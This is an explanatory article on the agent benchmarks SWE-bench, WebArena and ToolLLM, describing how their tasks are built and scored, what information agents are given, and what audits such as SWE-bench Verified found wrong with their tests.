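# SWE-bench, WebArena and ToolLLM: what they measure and what domain-specific benchmarks add

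## What agent benchmarks are, and the claim about the information they supply

An agent benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that measures how well a language model can get things done, rather than how well it answers questions. On its own, a language model only turns text into text. An agent is a language model that acts in steps. It calls a tool, reads the result and chooses the next action until it finishes the task or uses up its budget. Developers make this possible with a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers from Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, points out that a score therefore always measures the model and scaffold together.

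An agent benchmark has five parts. The task states a problem and a condition for success. The environment is where the agent acts, such as a folder of source code, a website or a customer database. The tools are the actions the agent can take, such as opening a file or clicking a button. The scorer, usually a program but sometimes a second language model or a person, determines whether an attempt succeeded. Where possible, it checks the environment instead of relying on the agent's own report. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent may say that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. The success rate is the share of tasks that pass, which doesn't show how much results vary between runs. An agent that succeeds 75% of the time on a single attempt succeeds on three attempts in a row only about 42% of the time.

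*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) sets out two conditions for a meaningful score. Task validity means that an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the ability being tested. Outcome validity means that the scorer reports success if and only if the agent solved the task. The first condition fails in τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. Some of its airline requests are impossible by design, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and an agent that returns nothing passes them. This do-nothing agent passed 38% of the airline tasks with no knowledge of ticketing rules, and it beat an agent built on GPT-4o. A benchmark can therefore appear to require professional knowledge when it does not. The opposite error is a false negative, in which the scorer rejects a correct solution. These problems all concern construct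 validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers claim it measures.

SWE-bench, WebArena and ToolLLM date from 2023, and *AI Agent Systems*, a 2026 review, still lists all three among the widely used benchmarks.

- SWE-bench tests software repair. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, took 2,294 real bug reports and feature requests from 12 open-source Python projects; the agent edits the project's code, and software tests decide whether the edit works. The share of tasks in which it passes all the required tests is the resolve rate, and the human-written change that serves as the reference solution is the gold patch.
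- WebArena tests the use of websites. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *WebArena*, built working copies of a shop, a discussion forum, a code-hosting site and a store-management system, and wrote 812 tasks for them.
- ToolLLM concerns programming interfaces, or APIs, through which one program requests data or a service from another. Qin, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *ToolLLM*, report a pass rate, the share of instructions that a language-model judge deems completed within a budget.

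The names ToolLLM and ToolBench are often confused. ToolLLM is a framework for building data, training a model and evaluating it. ToolBench is its dataset, which contains 16,464 interfaces with instructions and worked solutions. The dataset's first purpose was training, and *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (Hu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) accordingly places ToolLLM in the shift from prompting models to use tools towards training them to do so. Later papers often use "ToolBench" to mean the test, and a separate 2023 dataset with 232 interfaces has the same name.

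### Where the needed information comes from

An agent can get the information it needs from three places. Prompt-exposed information is what it receives before it acts, which includes the task text, the rules, the tool descriptions and any supplied files. Discoverable information is missing from the prompt, but the agent can find it by acting, for example by searching a codebase or a website. The rest has to come from the model's own knowledge, which includes common sense, general competence and specialist knowledge. Specialist knowledge means the facts, methods and conventions of a field that a competent outsider would lack.

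One task in WebArena is "When was the last time I bought shampoo". The date is only in the environment, so the agent has to open the purchase history and check the orders until it finds the latest one that includes shampoo. The task requires little knowledge from the model itself beyond the fact that online shops keep a list of past orders.

Geochemistry provides a contrast. PHREEQC is a program that computes the chemistry of water, including which minerals it will dissolve or deposit. *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (Zhang, Qomi and colleagues, 2026) contains 200 multiple-choice questions that an agent answers by writing an input file, running the program and finding the right figure in the output. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026), which uses similar questions, includes the prompt given to its agents. The prompt assigns the role of an expert geochemist, lists four tools and forbids answering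 from memory. A reference file in the agent's workspace lists the valid species, minerals and gases. Neither the prompt nor the file explains how to turn a question into a simulation. That step requires a specialist's knowledge of whether the problem calls for water at equilibrium, a reaction that takes time, or water moving through rock. The simulator then computes the number, whose accuracy depends on the set-up. A numerical answer has quantitative grounding when it follows from the right data, formula or simulation, with correct units and assumptions.

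The results fit this division fairly well. Without the simulator, Claude Opus 4.6 answered 42.0% of the questions correctly, or 38.0% when told to reason step by step. With the simulator it reached 83.5%, so neither the question nor the model's memory contained most of the answers. GPT-5.2 reached only 54.0% with the same tools. Chemistry may explain some of the gap, but part of it came from trouble reading long files. GPT-5.2 rose to 61.5% when the program's output came back as plain text, cut off at 100,000 characters, instead of as a searchable table of contents.

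The four answer options also give the agent information that a working geochemist doesn't have. According to the printed prompt, if the agent's value matches none of them, its input is probably wrong and it should run the simulation again.

Which of the three places a piece of information belongs to depends on the scaffold. In the first SWE-bench experiments, the models could not browse the code; a search program picked files and pasted them into the prompt. Later agents open the files themselves, so the same code has gone from prompt-exposed to discoverable without any change to the task. Researchers sometimes go further and use an oracle setting, in which they give the agent the files, tools or documents that they know to be the right ones. Tools also make the three places harder to separate, because expertise can be built into them. *LIBERO-Agent* (2026), a benchmark for controlling robots,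 leaves out ready-made modules for perception and movement because these can supply part of the capability being evaluated. PHREEQC likewise does thermodynamic calculations that the agent would otherwise have to know how to do. A model's own knowledge may also include remembered answers, which are not expertise, if the tasks or their solutions were in its training data. Researchers call this contamination.

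### Three claims in the critics' view

The complaint against the established benchmarks exists in several versions. Maloo (2026), in *KWBench*, a test built from professional scenarios, argues that existing benchmarks start from a correctly framed problem and check only whether the model can execute. *General Agent Evaluation* observes that benchmarks depend on prompts, context and connecting software that people have written for them. Others object to the choice of tasks. Taken apart, the view comes to three claims, and each could be true without the others:

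1. The established benchmarks cover a narrow range of work.
2. They supply, or let the agent look up, most of what a solution needs.
3. Domain-specific benchmarks, whose tasks come from one profession or science and need its specialist knowledge, measure something that the established ones miss.

The claim about range is the easiest to check, since this mostly requires comparing the benchmarks' tasks with a list of what people do at work. The papers that introduced the benchmarks support much of it. WebArena's creators chose its four kinds of website using about 200 samples from their own browser histories, and SWE-bench draws on a dozen projects in one programming language. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026) describes WebArena and similar tests as mostly simple tasks that are easy to verify, such as navigating to a page and finding a particular fact. *CocoaBench* (2026) says that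 agent benchmarks in general each capture "a useful but limited slice", and contrasts them with GDPval, a collection of professional work from 44 occupations. GDPval's breadth makes scoring less reliable, since its main score depends on experts comparing finished pieces of work, and the experts agree with one another only about 71% of the time. The claim applies less clearly to ToolBench, whose interfaces span 49 categories, including sports, finance and weather. Its topics are broad, even though every task involves picking an interface and calling it correctly.

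The claim about the information these benchmarks supply has a strong and a weak form. The strong form is that the prompt alone is enough to complete the task. Read literally, this is false for the shampoo task, because the prompt does not contain the date. It is also hard to believe for SWE-bench, where the average problem description is 195 words long and the average codebase has 438,000 lines. ToolLLM comes closest, because its scaffold gives the model the documentation for each available interface, but even there the live data arrive only after a call. The weak form is that a task needs little specialist knowledge beyond what the prompt and the environment provide. This form is consistent with all these examples, and it is the one that matters for the comparison with domain-specific benchmarks.

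Supplying some information is good benchmark design. Anthropic's guide recommends that the task description make clear everything the scorer checks. It gives the example of a task that asked for a script without saying where to put it, while the tests looked for it in one particular place, so an agent could fail through no fault of its own. The critics' point applies only to information about how to complete a task, not to information about what counts as completing it.

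The weak form of the claim conflicts with the SWE-bench paper, in which Jimenez and colleagues write that solving the tasks takes the skills and knowledge of experienced software engineers. *AgentEscapeBench* (2026) makes a different criticism of benchmarks. It argues that when tasks come from familiar domains, a model can succeed largely because it already knows the workflow, so its own puzzles avoid familiar domains. This criticism and the critics' complaint that the tasks require too little specialist knowledge can both be right only if programming knowledge is so common in training data that it no longer counts as specialist. Much also depends on who the "competent outsider" is, since almost everything in a SWE-bench task is specialist knowledge to a historian, but much less of it is to a programmer who has never seen the project.

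Experiments can help test the claim about the information benchmarks supply by changing what the agent receives while keeping the task the same. If removing a document or rule from the prompt lowers scores, the agent was relying on it. If adding expert guidance raises scores, the agent lacked that knowledge or failed to use it. Some prompts contain very little information. *Where Knowledge and Authority Sit Changes What an Agent Benchmark Can Resolve* (2026) gives its agent a list of participants, a neutral objective and an output format, but no policy, goal or description of what the other participants can do. However, *SWE-bench Science* (2026), which sets repair tasks in scientific software, reports that adding information can raise average scores without necessarily producing more exact repairs. Audits of tasks and tests are also relevant to the claim, because a leaked solution or a missing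 requirement changes what the agent had to know.

Low scores on a domain-specific benchmark are weak evidence that it adds information, because a harder test can still rank models in the same order as SWE-bench. Stronger evidence would be models ranking differently on the two kinds of test, failures caused by missing expertise or wrong quantities, or domain scores that predict performance in real jobs when general scores do not. *SKILLS* (2026), a benchmark for telecommunications operations, provides some evidence of the second kind by measuring how much agents improve when they receive domain knowledge.

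### The dispute over "general"

The literature disagrees on whether SWE-bench, WebArena and ToolLLM are general benchmarks, though critics often contrast them with domain-specific ones. *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026) lists SWE-bench and WebArena among tests of "general agentic capabilities". *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, calls SWE-bench and its variants the best measure of such capabilities for years. In *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*, Li, Ming and colleagues (2026) introduce General AgentBench because they regard the existing benchmarks as domain-specific, with designers fitting the environment and tools to one category of task, for example a terminal for software or a browser for the web. *Implicit Intelligence* (2026) also describes SWE-bench, WebArena and ToolBench as early efforts on specific domains.

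Surveys do not settle whether these benchmarks are general or domain-specific. *A Survey on Evaluation of LLM-based Agents* (Yehudai, Eden and colleagues, 2026) lists SWE-bench and WebArena under particular applications and ToolBench under the basic skill of tool use, with a separate heading for generalist agents. *A Survey on Large Language Model Benchmarks* (Ni, Chen and colleagues, 2025) sorts 283 benchmarks into general, domain-specific and "target-specific", and puts agents in the last group. *SKILLS* groups SWE-bench with tests of medicine and law, but treats ToolBench as covering general-purpose interfaces.

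Most of this disagreement is more about what "general" means than about facts. The word can describe the range of tasks, and SWE-bench is plainly not general in that sense. It can describe the skills a task uses, such as planning, searching and recovering from errors, which an agent needs in any line of work. It can also mean that a task requires no specialist knowledge. The critics' argument depends on this last meaning, which is also the one in dispute.

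The sense matters because the two groups that find the benchmarks too narrow want opposite remedies. General AgentBench takes 50 of its own tasks from a human-checked version of SWE-bench. It is general because the agent sees the tools of every domain at once and has to work out which ones apply, and most models score lower that way. Li and colleagues want less predictable requests across many fields, while advocates of domain-specific benchmarks want deeper requests within a single field. A drop in scores on General AgentBench is evidence that choosing among tools is hard, but it doesn't show whether an agent knows any chemistry.

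## How SWE-bench, WebArena and ToolLLM set tasks and score them

How much an agent is given at the start depends a good deal on where its tasks came from. For SWE-bench, Jimenez and colleagues took old problems from software projects, along with the descriptions written by the people who reported them. Zhou and colleagues wrote the WebArena tasks themselves, for websites whose contents they control. For ToolLLM, Qin and colleagues picked the interfaces, then had ChatGPT write requests that those interfaces could serve.

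### SWE-bench

Open-source developers usually keep a public record of their work on GitHub, a site that hosts code. Anyone can report a bug or request a feature by opening an issue, a ticket with a title and a description. A developer with a solution submits a pull request, a proposed set of code changes, and the maintainers merge it if they approve. An old issue with a merged pull request is therefore a real problem with a known solution, and if the developer added tests, a program can run them to check other solutions. Earlier coding benchmarks mostly set self-contained puzzles that take a few lines of code. Jimenez and colleagues wanted tasks in which a model has to find the relevant code in a large codebase and change it without breaking anything.

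SWE-bench draws its tasks from 12 of the most downloaded Python packages, because popular projects tend to be better maintained and more thoroughly tested. These projects had 93,139 pull requests. The first filter kept the 11,407 that had been merged, resolved an issue and changed at least one test file. For each of these, the researchers installed the project as it stood before the change, added the new tests and ran them, then applied the developer's fix and ran them again. They dropped the candidate if anything failed to install or run, or if no test went from failing to passing. They also dropped tasks whose tests call a function or class that first appears in the fix, since nobody can guess a name that the issue doesn't mention. This left 2,294 tasks, about one in forty of the original pull requests.

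SWE-bench's tasks are spread very unevenly. Django, a framework for building websites, accounts for 850 of them, and Flask, a smaller framework, for only 11. Another 820 tasks, or 36%, come from four libraries for technical work: SymPy (computer algebra), scikit-learn (machine learning), xarray (labelled arrays of data) and astropy (astronomy). A bug in one of these libraries can still be an ordinary programming mistake that takes no knowledge of the field to fix. The copy of the tasks on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, includes one from astropy in which a line of code should replace the letter E with D in the exponents of numbers before the program writes them to an astronomical data file. The line fails because the replacement produces a changed copy that the code never stores, which a Python programmer can spot without knowing any astronomy.

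The model receives the issue text and the whole codebase as it stood before the fix, but not the tests or the gold patch. It has to return a patch, a file that lists which lines to remove and which to add. The dataset also stores comments posted before work on the fix began. These may suggest how to solve the problem, but Jimenez and colleagues didn't use them in their experiments.

The average gold patch edits 32.8 lines across 1.7 files, in a codebase of about 3,000 files. A few very large patches raise the average, and the largest edits 5,888 lines. The median gold patch changes about 15 lines in a single function, and the median issue is 140 words long, compared with an average of 195. A typical task therefore requires writing little code, and much of the work is finding where to make the change.

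To score an attempt at a SWE-bench task, a program restores the original codebase, adds the hidden tests, applies the model's patch and runs the tests. Fail-to-pass tests failed before the developer's fix and passed after it, so they check whether the patch solves the problem. Pass-to-pass tests passed both before and after the fix, so they check whether the patch breaks anything that used to work. The task counts as resolved only if every test in both groups passes. There is no partial credit, and a test that produces no result counts as a failure. The median task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests.

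This scoring lets the model solve the problem in its own way, since the program never compares its patch with the gold patch. But the tests come only from the test files that the original developer edited, so a patch could break a distant part of the project and still pass. The tests also don't measure code quality, and Jimenez and colleagues warn that models often write code that is less thorough, efficient or readable than a person's.

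#### A worked example: the username validator

The task django__django-11099 concerns two validators, pieces of code that check whether a new username contains only permitted characters. Both used the pattern `^[\w.@+-]+$`, where `^` marks the start of the text and `$` is supposed to mark the end. Grosse explains in *UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames* that in Python `$` also matches when the text ends with a line break. Django would therefore accept a username with a line break at the end.

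The prompt includes Grosse's explanation of the cause, the name of the module that contains both validators, and a corrected pattern, `\A[\w.@+-]+\Z`. Grosse calls the required change trivial, and the ticket is flagged "easy pickings". The developer who fixed it confirmed that `^` and `\A` behave identically here, then kept the first symbol of the existing pattern and changed only the last, in two places in one file. According to the copy on Hugging Face, the task has three fail-to-pass tests. Two cover the validators, and the third covers the help text of a password validator that has no obvious connection with the problem.

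*Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces* (2026) describes how an agent handled this task. It searched for the file, opened it, found both patterns and changed them. Its first two test scripts crashed because they lacked Django's settings. It then wrote a simpler script that tested the patterns directly and confirmed that they now rejected a line break. It never ran Django's own tests. According to the paper, the agent identified the cause of the bug, but it had just read an explanation of that cause in the issue. It only had to find a named file, edit it and check the result.

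This is about as close as SWE-bench comes to the strong claim that the prompt contains everything a solution needs. Other tasks give the agent less information. In another Django issue, the tool that restarts the server after a code change occasionally crashes with the message "embedded null byte". The reporter supplies an error trace and suspects Pathlib, Python's library for handling file paths, but says they don't know why the crash happens or how to reproduce it. The reference fix changes the code in just one place, according to a second dataset on Hugging Face that lists the lines each fix touches. The edit is no larger than the one to the validators, but the agent has to work out the cause for itself.

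A detailed issue doesn't guarantee success either. In one task, the documentation generator Sphinx ignored a setting when it formatted the "Other Parameters" section, and the reporter included the code that seemed to be at fault. SWE-Llama, a model that Jimenez and colleagues trained for this kind of work, edited the correct function but made it behave as if the setting were always on, so it failed a hidden test with the setting off. The gold patch checked the setting the same way a neighbouring function did, so the information the model missed was close to the line it edited.

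The first SWE-bench scores were very low. Claude 2 resolved 1.96% of the tasks, or about 45, and ChatGPT-3.5 resolved 0.17%. These models weren't agents and had to write a finished patch without running any code. Claude 2 produced a patch that the scorer could apply for only 43% of the tasks, so many attempts failed before any tests ran. The SWE-bench website lists a score of 12.47% for SWE-agent, the same team's follow-up system and its first agent. Scores have since risen far above that.

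### WebArena

Live websites are hard to use in a benchmark because they change without warning and use CAPTCHA puzzles to block automated visitors. Earlier researchers often simplified the sites or saved a fixed set of pages. For WebArena, Zhou and colleagues built working copies of sites with open-source software and filled them with data from real ones, so that the copies would be realistic and identical for every agent. They include a shop with about 90,000 products, a forum with 127,390 posts and a code-hosting site with 300 projects. Anyone can download the copies, run them on their own computer and reset them to the same starting state.

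The agent also has a map of the north-eastern United States, a calculator, a scratchpad and an offline copy of Wikipedia. It can consult the manuals for the code-hosting site and the store software, for example to look up how to add a product to a store. The agent starts logged in to each site as a particular user. On the shopping site, the user is a customer who has placed more than 35 orders in two years.

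The formal description has four parts, E = ⟨S, A, O, T⟩:

- S is the set of possible states of the websites, including everything in their databases.
- A is the set of actions, such as clicking, typing, scrolling, switching tabs or going to an address.
- O is the set of observations. An observation consists of the page's address, the open tabs and the content of the page in front.
- T is the transition function, T: S × A → S, which gives the next state when the agent takes an action. It is deterministic, so the same action in the same state always has the same effect.

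At each step, the agent chooses an action based on the instruction, the current observation and the history of earlier actions and observations. At the end, a reward function determines from the actions and resulting states whether the attempt succeeded.

In WebArena, states (S) include everything that exists in the environment, while observations (O) include only what the agent can see. The date of the customer's last shampoo order is in the state from the start, but the agent sees it only when it opens the right order. Discoverable information is anything in the state that the agent has not yet observed.

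The first agents read each page as an accessibility tree, a text outline in which every button, link and field has a number, and pressed a button by giving its number. Their prompt contained the available actions, some rules, two short worked examples and the address of a page with links to all the sites. It explained how to operate a browser, but not how to complete the task. The agents had less memory than the formal description allows, since they saw only the current page and their previous action.

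#### Writing and scoring the tasks

Zhou and colleagues wrote WebArena's instructions to require more than one or two actions. They filled in the blanks in 241 templates to make 812 tasks, an average of 3.3 per template. One template, for example, asks the agent to create an account on one site that matches the user's account on another. Tasks from the same template usually call for similar reasoning, so the benchmark contains fewer than 812 distinct problems. They can still differ in difficulty. One template asks the agent to "fork" code projects (make personal copies of them). Copying a single named project is easy, but copying all of Facebook's projects takes many repetitions. In one analysis of 61 templates, GPT-4 solved every variant of only four.

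Some tasks ask for information, and the scorer compares the agent's answer with a reference answer. Two people worked out each reference answer separately, and a third decided if they disagreed. The comparison takes one of three forms:

- `exact_match` accepts only an answer identical to the reference. It suits a question such as which customer has cancelled the most orders, where the reference is a name.
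- `must_include` accepts any answer that contains the reference text. A request for a customer's name and email address uses it twice, once for each item.
- `fuzzy_match` passes the question, the reference and the agent's answer to GPT-4, which judges whether the two answers mean the same thing. An answer that it judges partially correct gets no credit.

The judgements GPT-4 makes here are fairly easy. Only 82 tasks depend on them, and 49 of those only require recognising a date or a length of time in a different format. In a manual check of 40 examples, GPT-4's judgement matched the researchers' in 39.

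Other tasks ask the agent to reach a certain page or change something on a site. For these, a program checks the page's address, its content or the site's database, regardless of the steps the agent took. For example, if the task is to post a question about needing a car in New York, the program finds the user's latest post, checks that it is in the New York forum and looks for the phrase "a car in NYC" in its text.

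Some instructions are deliberately impossible. For example, the shop doesn't publish a telephone number, so the correct response to a request for one is "N/A". These tasks test whether an agent will report that it cannot find something instead of making it up. They also reward an agent that gives up too readily, much as τ-bench's impossible requests did.

#### A worked example: two travel times

One task asks the agent to compare the walking and driving times from AMC Waterfront, a cinema in the Pittsburgh area, to Randyland, an art attraction in the city. The agent can open the map, get directions between the two places and note the driving time, then switch to walking and note that time. The reference answers are 21 minutes for driving and 2 hours 58 minutes for walking. The scorer uses `fuzzy_match` for both because it has to accept "2:58" as well as "2h58min" and check that each time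 is given for the right mode of travel.

The map's software finds the routes and estimates the times, so the agent doesn't calculate the numbers in its answer. The task requires knowing what a map site is for and keeping the two times distinct, but it doesn't require a walking speed, a distance or a formula. Although the instruction uses the word "compare", the agent doesn't need to subtract one time from the other. The numbers are quantitatively grounded in a thin sense, since they come from the right data and have the right units. An agent that estimated the times sensibly from the distance would probably fail, because the reference answer is whatever the map displayed.

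The biggest difference between WebArena and PHREEQC-MCQ-200 is that the latter's geochemistry questions require the agent to design the simulation itself. In WebArena's map task, the place names in the instruction and the two ways of travelling already determine the set-up.

#### Human performance and first scores

Zhou and colleagues took one task from each of 170 templates and gave them to five computer science graduate students to measure human performance. The students succeeded on 78.24% of the tasks and took 110 seconds on average. They did slightly worse on questions that ask for information (74.68%) than on the rest (81.32%). About half of their failures were slips, such as giving the distance instead of the travel time or leaving out part of an answer. Most of the tasks therefore seem easy for this group, and a score somewhat above 78% would not show unusual ability in an agent.

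Zhou and colleagues say that many of the tasks need domain-specific knowledge, because an average user may not know what a merge request is (the code-hosting site's name for a pull request) or how to create a product in a store's management system. The human participants were computer science students, who know the first and can probably work out the second. The general public would probably score lower. Even so, most of this knowledge is about how to use software. A task in a store's management system may not require the agent to decide what the store should sell or at what price.

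When WebArena was released, GPT-4 had the highest success rate of any model tested, 14.41%, or 11.70% when the prompt also told it what to do if a task was impossible. Students completed 78.24% of the tasks they tried, but the comparison is rough because they attempted only a sample of the tasks and the models attempted all 812.

### ToolLLM

In 2023 ChatGPT and GPT-4 could call programming interfaces fairly well, but open models such as LLaMA could not, and there was little material to train them on. To teach open models this skill, Qin and colleagues needed a very large number of example requests with solutions. They generated nearly all of these automatically and used the same method to produce the test's instructions.

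The interfaces come from RapidAPI, an online marketplace where developers offer access to services such as weather reports, sports results and currency data. A "tool" on RapidAPI is a bundle of related interfaces. The researchers collected 10,853 tools with 53,190 interfaces, tested them, and removed those that were broken or slow or that returned useless responses. This left 3,451 tools with 16,464 interfaces. For each interface, they saved the documentation, including what the interface does, which parameters it needs and an example response.

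To create the requests, the researchers first sampled a small set of interfaces and gave their documentation to ChatGPT. ChatGPT then wrote requests that those interfaces could help with and listed the relevant interfaces for each one. For requests that combine several tools, the researchers sampled two to five tools from the same category or collection, because tools chosen at random rarely fit together. The whole process produced nearly 200,000 requests.

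ToolBench starts with a set of tools and has ChatGPT write requests to fit them, whereas people at work usually start with a problem and then look for a tool. ChatGPT is told to invent a value for every parameter the interfaces require, so a request can't just mention "an address" but has to give the road and district. ChatGPT is also told not to name the interfaces, which leaves the agent to match the parts of the request to the available tools.

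In one of the examples that ChatGPT received, a user wants to name a newborn cat after the basketball player Kobe Bryant and hold a party for it, and asks for cat facts, basketball news and a hotel near home in downtown Houston. The available tools are for basketball news, cat facts and hotels. An agent has to match each part of the request to a tool, put Houston into the hotel search and combine the results, but it doesn't need to know anything about cats, basketball or the hotel trade.

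Scientific subjects don't necessarily make the requests more demanding. In another example, a user writing a research paper on exercise asks for cricket articles about the health benefits of sport and for the chemical elements associated with exercise, mentioning iron and its effect on bone marrow. Answering that properly would take some physiology, but the interface the example lists as relevant is "Get All Chemical Elements". This supports the critics' point about depth, although two sample requests aren't enough to tell how common such mismatches are in the full dataset.

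#### Searching for a solution

ChatGPT also produced the solutions in ToolBench. At each step, it wrote a short thought, chose an interface, filled in the parameters and received the real response. ReACT, the standard method at the time, follows a single path of such steps. If the model makes a bad call early, it may repeat the error or build on it until it runs out of steps.

Qin and colleagues replaced the single path with a depth-first search over a tree of possible paths. The model follows one path until it has an answer or gives up. If it gives up, the scaffold returns it to an earlier step, gives it a record of what it has already tried there and prompts it to try something different. A breadth-first search would take more computation because it would develop many paths side by side, when one successful path is enough.

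In a preliminary test, ChatGPT's pass rate was 35.3% with ReACT and 63.8% with the search. Part of the gain came from making more attempts, since repeating ReACT until it used as many resources as the search raised the pass rate to 44.5%. The researchers then ran the search on all the generated requests and kept only the 126,486 successful solutions, which they used to train ToolLLaMA, a version of LLaMA.

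#### The oracle interfaces and the two scores

The test checks whether ToolLLaMA can handle new requests for tools it was trained on, new tools from a familiar category, and tools from a category it wasn't trained on. In the main test, every model receives the oracle interfaces, the set that the researchers sampled before ChatGPT wrote the request. An agent therefore works with a handful of interfaces that the request was probably built around, and doesn't have to search through all 16,464. It still has to choose among them, because the set can include interfaces that the request doesn't need.

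ToolLLM says that giving a model a preselected "oracle" set of suitable interfaces represents a user who specifies which ones to use. The same paper criticises earlier datasets for assuming that users will pick the ideal set by hand, which it calls infeasible with so many interfaces. It therefore adds a separate search model that recommends five interfaces for a request. ToolLLaMA was tested both with this search model and with the oracle set. All the other models received only the oracle set, so the published ranking compares how well models use suitable tools, not how well they find them.

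ToolBench has no fixed reference answers because its APIs return data that changes over time and many different sequences of calls can satisfy the same request. Instead, ChatGPT judges each solution at least four times, and the majority verdict decides the result.

ToolLLM's pass rate counts some answers that don't satisfy the user's request, so a pass rate of 70% can mean that fewer than 70% of users got what they asked for. The judge first considers whether the request is solvable with the tools supplied. If it is, the model passes if it fully satisfies the request, or if it has tried all the interfaces and none returned anything useful. If the request is unsolvable, refusing or giving up passes, while inventing an answer fails. These rules avoid penalizing a model for broken interfaces, and they discourage fabrication.

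The win rate compares two solutions to the same request. A solution that passes beats one that fails. If both pass or both fail, the judge considers how much useful information the answer contains, whether it accurately describes what the model did, and how well it explains any failure. The judge also looks at how far the model got, how many potentially useful interfaces it tried and whether it made redundant calls. The published results compare each model with ChatGPT using ReACT, so a win rate of 50% means the two do equally well.

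Neither score involves checking numbers against an independent source. If an interface returns a wrong exchange rate and the agent reports it faithfully, the rules give no basis for marking the answer down.

To test the judge, Qin and colleagues asked people to assess solutions to 300 test requests from each of several systems. The judge agreed with them on 87.1% of pass verdicts and 80.3% of win verdicts, which compare solutions. Some disagreement is unavoidable, because human experts often disagreed with one another about which solution was better. One might prefer a quick answer from a few calls, while another might prefer a slower one that cross-checks its information. The test may also favour models that work the way ChatGPT does, because ChatGPT wrote the requests, produced the solutions that trained ToolLLaMA and judged the results. The agreement figures don't measure this possible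 bias.

GPT-4 with the depth-first search had the best scores at launch, with a pass rate of 71.1% and a win rate of 70.4%. With the same search, the pass rate was 66.7% for ToolLLaMA, 64.8% for ChatGPT and 22.6% for Claude 2. Two other open models, Vicuna and Alpaca, passed none of the requests. The scaffold mattered as much as the choice between the two OpenAI models, since ChatGPT with the depth-first search had a higher pass rate than GPT-4 with ReACT (57.2%).

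### What each benchmark supplies, leaves out and checks

The best launch scores were 1.96% on SWE-bench, 14.41% on WebArena and 71.1% on ToolLLM, but they can't be used to compare the benchmarks' difficulty. SWE-bench required a complete patch in one attempt, while ToolLLM gave models suitable tools, let them try several paths and sometimes counted giving up as a pass. The sources of information are easier to compare. ToolLLM supplies the most at the start, while WebArena leaves most of the facts on its sites for the agent to find. The amount SWE-bench supplies varies by issue, and it relies most on the model's own technical knowledge.

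| Benchmark | Supplied at the start | Left for the agent to discover | Needed from the model's own knowledge | Checked by the scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | The issue text and the codebase before the fix; some issues also give the cause or the solution | The code to change, how it interacts with other code and, in many tasks, the cause of the problem | Python and debugging; in some tasks, possibly the subject of the library | Whether all the hidden fail-to-pass and regression tests pass |
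| WebArena | The instruction, the browser actions and rules, two worked examples and logged-in accounts | Facts and functions on the sites, such as past orders, travel times and the contents of manuals | How common kinds of website work; for some tasks, terms and procedures from software development or store management | Whether the answer matches a reference, or whether the site is in the required state |
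| ToolLLM (main test) | A request with parameter values, and documentation for a small set of suitable interfaces | The live data, and which interfaces return something useful | How to read documentation, fill in parameters and combine results; little knowledge of the subject in the examples above | Whether a language-model judge accepts the answer or the reason for giving up; for the win rate, which of two solutions it prefers |

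## What audits found in the tasks, the tests and the training data

Since 2024, several groups have audited SWE-bench, WebArena and ToolBench. They found tests that reject correct work, tests that accept wrong work, solutions left where an agent can copy them, and interfaces that no longer respond. Each fault changes what an agent has to know to pass, so these findings are directly relevant to the claim that the benchmarks supply most of what a solution needs.

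### The making of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI wanted to use SWE-bench to track how well its models could work on their own, but found that some tasks were almost impossible. One concerns a scikit-learn setting that users can change but the code ignores. The hidden test passes only if the program issues a warning in the exact words the developers agreed on while discussing the fix, and the agent never sees that discussion.

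OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that 93 developers with Python experience then reviewed 1,699 randomly chosen tasks. Three of them separately rated each task from 0 to 3 on how much the issue left unclear and how likely the tests were to reject a valid solution. OpenAI discarded a task if any of the three gave it a 2 or a 3 on either question or reported another major fault. Reviewers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for unclear descriptions and 61.1% for unfair tests, and the filter removed 68.3% in total. OpenAI chose 500 of the remaining tasks for SWE-bench Verified. Since one strict reviewer was enough to remove a task, 68.3% probably overstates the share of defective tasks, and OpenAI calls the filter overzealous.

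GPT-4o resolved 33.2% of the new set with the best open-source scaffold, up from 16% on the original. Part of this rise came from the new set having easier tasks, only 45 of its 500 being ones that would take an experienced developer more than an hour. But the success rate also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, which would be expected if the filter had removed impossible tasks.

Because the filter removed tasks whose descriptions left something out, a typical task in SWE-bench Verified also gives the agent more of the information it needs than one in the original SWE-bench.

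### The audit of February 2026

By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines whether the remaining failures were due to the models' limitations or to flaws in the tasks. OpenAI selected the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every flaw they reported.

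The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of these tasks (59.4%). In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests were too narrow and required details of the code that a correct solution doesn't need. In 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for things the issue didn't specify. A further 5.1% had other faults.

The tests for the task pylint-4551 are too narrow. Pylint is a program that checks Python code, and the issue asks for its diagram tool to show the types that programmers have written next to their variables. The developer's solution added a function called `get_annotation`, which the tests import by name but the issue doesn't mention. An agent that solves the problem with a function of any other name fails with an import error before the tests check its work. Jimenez and colleagues had tried to drop tasks whose tests call newly created functions, but this one evidently got through.

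The tests for sympy-18199 cover more than the issue describes. The issue explains that `nthroot_mod`, a function that solves equations of the form xⁿ = a mod p, fails to return the solution zero when a is divisible by p. The developer's pull request also fixed two other issues and extended the function to moduli that are not prime. Because the tests cover all three issues, models often made the requested change but failed the tests for the other two.

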